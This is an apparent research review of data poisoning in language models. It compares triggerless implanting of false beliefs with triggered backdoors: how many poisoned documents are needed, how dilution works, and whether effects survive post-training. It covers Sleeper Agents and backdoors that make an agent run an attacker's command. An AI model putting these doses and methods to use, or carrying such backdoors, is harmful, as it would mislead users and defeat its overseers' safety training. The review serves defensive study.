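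A false law of gravity conflicts with much of what a model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects. Almost nothing else depends on whether a particular golfer joined a particular tour, and a model has learned no competing account of an event that happened after its training data ends. The researchers did not isolate conflict with prior knowledge as the cause, but their other results fit that explanation. They measured the probability that the original model gave to each false claim in multiple-choice questions. A simple curve based on this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's rating of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the outcome less well.

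The least plausible claims also needed more text. For most claims, the false belief appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but more documents kept strengthening belief in the egregious ones. Repeating documents worked less well than adding new ones. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions, while belief in the more plausible claims barely changed.

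The models' activations show a similar division. A probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes on a mixture of implanted and ordinary statements, and tested them on claims the probes had not seen. These probes recognised most of the false claims as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

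A model may still believe a false claim that a probe picks out. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes partly relied on this. Including true implanted claims should have reduced the problem, since the probes could not simply label all synthetic material as false, but documents about the false claims may still have contained more of these words than documents about the true ones.

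Churina and colleagues read off the answer each layer favoured and found that the false answer usually overtook the true one in roughly the last third of the layers. In the cheetah example, the true answer stayed ahead until layer 26. They then replaced the poisoned model's activations at the end of the prompt with those of a clean model, one layer at a time. At best, this restored the true preference in 56.8% of the flipped cases, and it worked less well when the false preference was stronger. Some of the true information therefore seems to survive in the earlier layers of a model that has changed its default answer. A model with a triggered backdoor can also keep the truth in its middle layers, so an investigator who finds it there can't tell which kind of poisoning took place.

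### The same documents with a cue

Even synthetic document finetuning can use something like a trigger. Slocum and colleagues put a special tag before each false document and mixed in ordinary web pages. Models trained without these steps mentioned the implanted claim in unrelated conversations, which would soon draw attention to a poisoned model. The steps did not stop models from giving the false answer to untagged questions about the subject. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, left the tag out because they wanted a model to recall the implanted claim during tests, and the model did seem to recall it in more contexts.

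*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a tag before its documents. The goal was a model that would believe whatever a safety tester wrote in the tag, so that testers would not have to train a new model for every false fact. The paper compared three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. At all three, the model soon believed the false fact when it was in the tag. When the tag was absent, the model trained at the lowest rate was no more likely than the original model to believe the fact, but the models trained at the two higher rates still believed it.

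This is close to a direct comparison of the two forms of poisoning. It suggests that the same kind of document can implant a belief that the model states only when cued or one that it states by default, depending partly on how strongly the developer trains on the document. An attacker who only publishes text does not control the learning rate. The tag also differs from a secret trigger because whoever writes the prompt has to state the falsehood.

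The cued beliefs extended to false facts that the model had never seen in training. On simple questions, the share of replies that acted on a new fact without mentioning the tag rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Using a tool that translates activations into words, Sutradhar and Roger also found that terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less often in the trained model's middle layers than in the original's. In this experiment, though, the cued beliefs were less resistant to argument than the default beliefs of models trained on a single false fact without a tag.

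### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a model accepts that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, it should also find it more likely that schools updated their science lessons in 2025. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a follow-up to this work, used probes to look for such changes in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The three implanted claims concerned wrong baking instructions, the dwarf planet, and mathematics whose results depend on location. For each claim, the experimenter wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, along with their negations. The table gives the average probability of truth that the probe assigned before and after training.

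| Implanted subject | Model | Implanted claim | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
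| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, the related statements became more probable for all three subjects, but the probabilities of unrelated control statements changed too. In the larger model, the controls mostly stayed the same, and the related statements became clearly more probable only for mathematics. Slocum and colleagues found wide generalisation in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they gave the model tasks and let it reason from the claim, whereas the probe measures how a model represents a statement as it reads it. Both results could hold, because a model could work out a consequence when a task requires it without having stored that consequence in advance.

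Training on false facts may also weaken a model's general distinction between true and false statements. The same experiments tested this with 40 plain statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*". In the original 8B model, the probe scored true statements 0.88 higher on average than false ones. After training on false facts, the difference fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left it almost unchanged, at 0.88 and 0.89. But training on correct mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so a change of subject can have a similar effect without any false text.

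Sutradhar and Roger ran a related test by asking models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. They subtracted the average probability a model gave to "real" for invented entities from the average it gave for real ones, so a perfect score is 1. Training on documents about one false fact lowered the score, while the model trained with tagged facts kept most of the original model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones. The models scored within noise of the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the change.

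Other side effects are harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues found that false facts sharply reduced performance on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, while continued pretraining without poison reduced it only modestly. Yet their 7-billion-parameter models became much better at a formal logic test after poisoning, for no obvious reason. In Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city experiments, Gemma 2 9B picked the correct capital in a guessing game 61.7% of the time after false training, compared with 88.1% for its matched control. It chose the implanted capital only 10.3 percentage points more often, so most of the additional errors were other wrong cities.

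### Medical misinformation in a large corpus

The experiments described so far concentrated false text on a few claims. In *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues instead simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train language models. AHRQ, the US health research agency, summarises the attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) as implanting false medical information in the dataset. One of the researchers' examples was an invented study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

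According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The attack used no trigger, and common open-source medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned. A benchmark could miss the poisoning if it covers the whole of medicine and the false text covers only a few topics, since a model can get those topics wrong and still earn a normal score. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites the result to argue that benchmark scores should not be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

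The result for a dose of 0.001% does not necessarily conflict with that of Churina and colleagues, whose models gave few false answers when 10% of the passages were false. The two percentages have different denominators, and on a narrow medical subject, false text making up 0.001% of a huge corpus could exceed all the true text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) offers some support for this explanation from models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. It compares unsupported medical claims in public training data with the replies of models trained on them. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' tendency to repeat it better than the number of supporting documents did. This is only a correlation, and widely supported claims may differ from the others in other ways.

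The wording of a question also affects how often models endorse such claims. The general-purpose models in the same work endorsed false claims about unsupported treatments in 10% of replies when asked directly about the evidence, and in 31% when the question was worded as if the claim were true. A patient who has already heard that a treatment works is likely to ask the second kind of question, so testing with only direct questions may underestimate the harm.

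Alber and colleagues also built software that checks a model's replies without access to its weights or training data. It compares the medical statements in a reply with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. It then flags any statements the graph does not support. In a simulation, the software caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in close to real time, and it can run on consumer hardware.

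That figure is the check's sensitivity, the share of harmful content it flags, so it misses about one harmful item in twelve. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct statements. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 replies are harmful and the check wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch about 9 harmful replies and raise about 50 false alarms. If a graph lacks recent findings, the check could also flag a statement because it is new.

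## How much poisoned data does each need?

Researchers measure the size of an attack by poison count, the number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data, or by poison rate, the share of the data they make up. The difference matters more as training sets grow. If an attack needs 0.001% of a corpus, the attacker has to write ten times as much when the corpus grows tenfold, while an attack that needs 250 documents takes no more work than before.

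Experiments on triggered backdoors mostly suggest that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, while one experiment on triggerless poisoning suggests that it depends on their share of the training data. A likely explanation is that clean text about a subject contradicts a false belief the model would express by default, but doesn't weaken the effect of a trigger that the text never mentions. This explanation has only partial support, and none of these experiments implanted a false fact.

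### Backdoors and the poison count

Earlier pretraining experiments usually let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allowed 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, making eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and ran every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

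The backdoor was designed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers tested a model by comparing the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, a smaller share of the data for larger models.

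| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each model's training, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. The pattern was clearest with 500 poisoned documents.

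Within a single model size, going from half to twice the usual data quadrupled the clean text but made little difference. So although larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have hidden the effect of dilution, this is probably not the full explanation.

Souly and colleagues extended the test with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch (the group of examples behind one update of the weights) made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

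They also gave the same poison to three copies of Pythia, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. All three reached a high attack success rate after four fully poisoned batches, so four times as much earlier clean training gave no protection. Four batches contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the training method, even if it barely changes with the amount of clean data.

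Fine-tuning allowed a wider range. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still decided the outcome. They fitted a formula to the results, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The researchers point out that other formulas could fit the same data, so extending the curve to much larger datasets is unreliable.

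The result was similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, to switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate therefore can't know exactly how many are needed.

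These backdoors made models produce gibberish, change language or comply with harmful requests, but none made a model state a false fact. The first two are simple behaviours that a model can apply to almost any prompt. More complex behaviours may need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 documents to implant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, and it worked on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. A false fact might fall in between, since the output is short but has to replace an answer the model already knows.

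### Triggerless poisoning and the poison rate

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Phantom Transfer* for a change of sentiment without a trigger. They fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 on short answers to everyday requests. Another model wrote the poisoned answers with a hidden slant in favour of Catholicism. To measure the effect, the researchers asked the trained model to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions and counted how often it named Catholicism.

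A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned. If the number of poisoned examples determined the effect, the larger dataset should have worked better.

When all 5,000 examples were poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as writing a story, the model named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 poisoned answers to moderately open-ended requests, it did so less than 20% of the time. The count and the rate were the same in both cases, so the content of the examples must have made the difference. A more open-ended request probably leaves more room for a slant to affect the answer.

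In other datasets, half the examples were poisoned answers to open-ended requests, and the researchers varied the other half. Filling that half with poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic, produced a much stronger effect than filling it with clean answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the poisoned answers to narrow questions carried some of the slant themselves or the clean answers weakened it.

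The evidence from this comparison of doses is weaker than the evidence from the 72 pretrained models, because the comparison used one target and one family of models, and Draganov and colleagues had too little computing power for full significance tests. Other work is consistent with the result, though. In its review of earlier experiments, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a related triggerless method in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. The transfer nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait.

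### A simple model of dilution

Suppose a corpus contains many pages stating that Texas is larger than California. Each page counteracts triggerless poisoning by making a model less likely to say the opposite when asked. But the pages don't counteract a backdoor that ties the false claim to a nonsense string, because they never show the model a true answer next to that string.

To put numbers on this, let F be the number of false statements a model has seen in some context and T the number of true statements it has seen in the same context. The simplest assumption is that the model learns to match their proportions:

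P(false answer in that context) = F / (F + T).

This is the same idea as the moving balance between "cheetah" and "tiger", applied to one context at a time.

Without a trigger, the context is the question itself, and T includes every true statement on the subject. With a trigger, T includes only the true statements that appear alongside it. If these make up a share r of all true statements, the probability of the false answer when the trigger is present becomes

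F / (F + rT).

The value of r is zero when the trigger is a string found only in the poisoned data, and one when the trigger is a topic. This is why clean examples about Biden weakened the slant that Yan and colleagues implanted with a topic trigger.

The table uses invented numbers. An attacker adds 250 false statements to a corpus, which then grows tenfold with no more poison added. The well-documented fact starts with 100,000 true statements and the obscure fact with 50, and both totals grow with the corpus.

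| Context | True statements in it, before → after | P of false answer, before | P of false answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented fact, no trigger | 100,000 → 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Obscure fact, no trigger | 50 → 500 | 83% | 33% |
| Well-documented fact, trigger found beside 1 in 1,000 true statements | 100 → 1,000 | 71% | 20% |
| Either fact, trigger found nowhere else | 0 → 0 | 100% | 100% |

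An attacker who wants the false answer half the time needs F to equal T. Without a trigger, that takes 100,000 false statements about the well-documented fact before the corpus grows and a million afterwards. For the obscure fact, it takes 50 before and 500 afterwards. A trigger therefore saves the attacker the most work on well-documented facts. A moderately uncommon trigger saves less than a rare one because it loses much of its advantage as the corpus grows.

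If nobody has written about a subject, T is zero and the formula gives the same result for triggerless poisoning as for a backdoor. This could be true of a small company, a minor official or a newly invented product. For the obscure fact, T stays at 50 and the probability stays at 83% even as the corpus grows, if the new text never mentions the subject. The medical topics that Alber and colleagues poisoned may have been similarly obscure.

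### How well the simple model holds up

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes close to testing the formula directly. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. In one corpus, the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, and each problem appeared once with each kind of solution. The formula predicts that the right solution should get 50% of the probability the model divides between the two. At 86 million parameters, it got 48.8%. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which made them a little more probable. On problems where both solutions were the same length, the right one got 49.3%. Results also stayed close to 50% in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

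The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Frequency matters, but these figures don't test the formula precisely, because a model that gave every false solution a probability of exactly 60% would prefer the false solution in every pair.

Inconsistent errors had less influence than you would expect from their number. In another test, Krestnikov paired each correct solution with one, two or four different random errors and added up the probability of all the wrong answers the error generator could have produced.

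| Wrong solutions per right one | Probability of a wrong answer under the formula | Observed in the 86-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 67% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% |

Unlike random errors, errors that follow a consistent rule can be predicted from the problem. This suggests that 250 documents repeating the same false claim would change a model's answers more than 250 documents with assorted mistakes. But consistent errors don't always displace the right answer. With one consistent false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, the right answer still had 56% of the probability.

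Clarke and colleagues tested the other half of the explanation, that clean data leave a backdoor intact. After training on risky financial advice, their model gave misaligned replies to all kinds of prompts. When they added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in ordinary instruction data, the misaligned replies appeared only with the trigger. The clean data suppressed the default behaviour but not the triggered one, as the push-back explanation predicts.

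Their main result is harder to fit into the formula. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to speak German. Every prompt for these lists included the name Michael, and none of the lists contained any German. The trained model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts without that name. With these added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The extra training steps didn't explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German.

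So clean data can make a backdoor stronger, which F / (F + rT) doesn't allow. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example includes both the task and the name, training ties the German to the task, because this takes a smaller change to the weights. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the task isn't responsible. Their own model of the process gives the fraction L of the trait that appears with the trigger as

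L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also brought the German replies down to zero.

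True statements on the web might similarly strengthen a triggered falsehood, because they answer the same question without the trigger, and that kind of contrast strengthened the backdoor here. But they might also weaken it, because a model trained on the truth 100,000 times could give the true answer even when the prompt contains the trigger. No experiment has shown which effect is larger for factual claims.

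#### A minimum dose

With a trigger found nowhere else, the formula gives a probability of 100% after a single poisoned document. Yet 100 documents weren't enough to make a model produce gibberish. A model starts out with strong habits, such as continuing English text in English, and a few contrary examples won't overcome them. One way to allow for this is to add a constant k to the denominator:

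F / (F + rT + k).

The pretraining results suggest that k is large enough that 100 poisoned documents are too few, and that k hardly grows with the amount of clean text.

Facts that nothing contradicts also need a minimum dose. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It began to learn them steadily only when their share passed 30%. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model lowers its loss more by using its weights for common patterns of language than for facts that rarely come up.

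The 20% figure can be misleading because it was spread over so many people that each biography took up only about 0.00006% of the text. An attacker with one claim to implant can repeat it far more often, and Gu and colleagues found that concentrating on fewer facts helped models learn them. The threshold also fell as models grew. A larger corpus makes each fact rarer, but the larger model trained on it can learn rarer facts, so the two effects may partly cancel. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in ordinary models, too, a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

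#### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every statement equal weight, however plausible it is. Slocum and colleagues needed more documents to implant egregious claims than plausible ones. A rare trigger wouldn't necessarily remove this difference, because an egregious claim conflicts with the model's other knowledge whether or not the trigger comes before the question. If the difference remains, k in the extended formula would be larger for an implausible claim. It might even grow with the corpus, as the model trains on more text that depends on the truth. If so, the constant number of poisoned documents found for gibberish wouldn't apply to claims that contradict well-established facts.

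Source quality is a smaller gap, or at least a less certain one. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models facing conflicting information followed the more formal and polished text. But attributing false claims to real institutions made no difference in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. A developer can also change the effective counts by filtering out poor sources or by training on good ones several times. For example, training on an encyclopedia ten times counts each true statement in it roughly ten times.

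Larger models may also be more affected by the same amount of poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on identical poisoned data about 30 public figures, and the 27-billion-parameter model's sentiment shifted toward more of the figures than the smaller models' did. If the same holds for false facts, this greater sensitivity could partly offset the dilution of poisoned data in a larger corpus.

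Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a different explanation for why backdoors need so little poisoned data. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, they analyse a simple classifier mathematically and argue that the reason is how networks learn their own features. In their analysis, cutting the poison rate a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model can learn the trigger as a new feature. This helps explain why a very low poison rate can be enough. It doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant as the training set grows, because the trigger still has to get stronger as the rate falls. The strength of a pattern added to an image also has no obvious equivalent in text.

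### Comparing the two results

The backdoor experiments and the sentiment experiment differ in more than the trigger. They also used different training stages, but that is probably the least serious difference, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant in fine-tuning too. A bigger problem is that the poisoned examples from Souly's team showed the target behaviour openly, while those of Draganov and colleagues carried only a faint slant. A faint signal might need a high poison rate with or without a trigger.

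The clean data also differed. In the sentiment experiment, it consisted of ordinary answers to everyday requests, with no arguments against Catholicism, so it could dilute the slant but not contradict it. The formula assumes that true statements about a subject contradict false ones and that text about other subjects has no effect. If neutral text on any subject also weakens a false belief, triggerless poisoning would become harder as a corpus grows, even for obscure facts.

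The poison rate can still matter when an attacker uses a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on preference training in which poison rates below about 5% failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all harmful requests. They also found that their own backdoor was weaker when the rate was so low that batches contained, on average, less than one poisoned example.

A fair comparison would implant the same falsehood both ways at several doses, and no published experiment seems to have done this. Draganov and colleagues implanted pro-Catholic sentiment with and without a trigger, but they tested only one dose of the triggered version, and the sentiment was an attitude, not a factual claim. After training on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, their models favoured Catholicism more often when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the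 trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much less well.

Sutradhar and Roger's tag experiments came closer to answering this question for factual claims, but they varied the learning rate and the number of different facts, not the amount of poisoned data for a single claim.

The missing experiment would use one obscure claim and one well-documented claim. For each, researchers would prepare two sets of false documents that differ only in whether they contain a trigger, and vary the number of false and true statements separately. If the push-back explanation is right, the shift in the model's default answers should depend on the fraction of statements that are false, while the gap between its answers with and without the trigger should depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents. If the triggered version also needs many more documents for the well-documented claim, then true statements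 make a backdoor harder to implant even when they never mention its trigger.

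## Does each survive later training?

An attacker who can only poison web text needs an effect that lasts through post-training. Some backdoors last, and false default beliefs can too, though the two main experiments give different impressions of how much of the false-belief effect remains.

### Testing both forms in one set-up

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a side-by-side test. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose code they used. Poisoned texts, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens. Each imitated a chat with an assistant, in the layout of one of five existing models. None of these layouts matched the one the finished models would use, because an outside attacker wouldn't know it.

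The researchers then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe replies, and applied direct preference optimisation with data from the same sources. They called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, so an attack could lose most of its strength and still count as persistent.

| Implanted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
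|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and no visible change without the trigger |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe replies |
| Favouring one product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

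The failure in the third row is weak evidence about whether post-training removes backdoors. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their October 2024 preprint that safety training had overwritten this backdoor. They withdrew that explanation in the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference, where they reported that the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training.

For the belief attack, the researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. They picked the favoured product at random but always promoted the false claim in factual comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. Each comparison had 50 questions, 40 for poisoning and 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

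When given two sentences to choose between, the finished models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper gives no exact figures for the increases, only a bar chart that ends at 25 percentage points. At least one model also generated a falsehood itself. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no and made up an area for each state.

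Before post-training, the researchers checked the belief attack only by reading sample replies, in which the model argued convincingly for the favoured printer brand. The experiment therefore shows that part of the shift survived both stages, but not how much was lost.

The triggered attack produced gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt, while the triggerless one shifted beliefs by at most 25 points. This doesn't show that triggers survive better, because the behaviours and measures differ, and the amounts of poisoned data probably do too. The researchers planned to release 105 models, covering seven poisoned datasets at five sizes and three stages of training. Four of those datasets were probably for the gibberish attack at different rates and two for the other backdoors, which leaves one for all 100 comparisons. If so, each comparison got about 0.001% of the training data, or a million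 tokens, while the main gibberish attack used a hundred times as much for a single behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates, down to 0.0001%, only for the gibberish backdoor, which persisted at rates of 0.001% and above. Their experiment therefore does not show how little poisoned text is enough to implant a lasting false belief.

### How much of a false preference remains?

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured a triggerless attack before and after fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Each model's poison favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison consisted of 40 short questions with slanted answers, repeated until they made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of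 the tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data, with no preference training.

As in the earlier experiment, they compared the probabilities of two opposite answers, this time on 20 new questions for each pair of companies. The table gives the results at a poison rate of 0.1%, as percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
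|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected all five models about equally at first, but the larger ones kept much less of the shift. Raising the poisoning rate hardly increased the shift that remained after fine-tuning. In the largest model, it was 2.3 points at a rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. With only 60 test questions across the three pairs, 2.6 points equals about one or two questions, so these last figures could be partly due to chance.

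This result is weaker than the word "persistent" in Zhang and colleagues' paper suggests. Part of the reason is that Zhang and colleagues required only a measurable difference, which a model could still show after losing most of the original shift. The amount of poison doesn't explain the gap. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the highest poisoning rate, some 52 million of them were about a single pair of companies. That is roughly 50 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison, if their comparisons shared one budget. Extra post-training can't explain the gap either, since Zhang and colleagues added preference training that Graf and colleagues left out.

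The prompt layout may matter more. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same layout as its poison, then tested the fine-tuned model in its new chat layout. The fall from 19.0 to 2.6 points therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and a new layout. Zhang and colleagues' poison included each slant in several chat layouts, which may have helped the slant carry over to a new one.

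Repetition could also have made the preference fragile. If a question and its answer take up about 50 tokens, 52 million tokens would repeat each of the 40 examples about 26,000 times, and a model can lower its loss on such text by memorising the sentences. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents made models use a false claim much more broadly. A preference stored as a few fixed sentences may be easier for fine-tuning to displace. But Zhang and colleagues also used only 40 questions per comparison, so repetition can't explain the whole difference.

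The choice of subject may also matter. Whether Citroen is better than Renault has no single correct answer, and chat training often encourages balanced replies to such questions. That could pull a model back towards neutrality without teaching it anything about cars. Training might have a different effect on a false claim about the height of a mountain, but Graf and colleagues tested no factual claims.

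Their experiment is the better guide to how much a model loses, because it has figures from before and after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues made more comparisons, also tested facts, and trained larger models. Together, the results support the claim that a default belief can survive ordinary post-training, but not that it usually survives at full strength. The downward trend with size is a reason to doubt that this kind of poison would have much lasting effect on a large commercial model. However, the trend comes from five small models and one fine-tuning recipe, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on beliefs in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

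### What happens to triggered backdoors?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) is the best-known work on whether safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger was present, for instance by writing code with security flaws, and then gave them safety training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of these behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

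Zhang and colleagues objected that Hubinger's team had implanted the backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only publish text on the web cannot do this. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that came only from pretraining text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of up to 0.1%. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by writing commands.

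The implanted behaviour was producing a command that would run an attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, and the other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from one of its employees. The table shows how often the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
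|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

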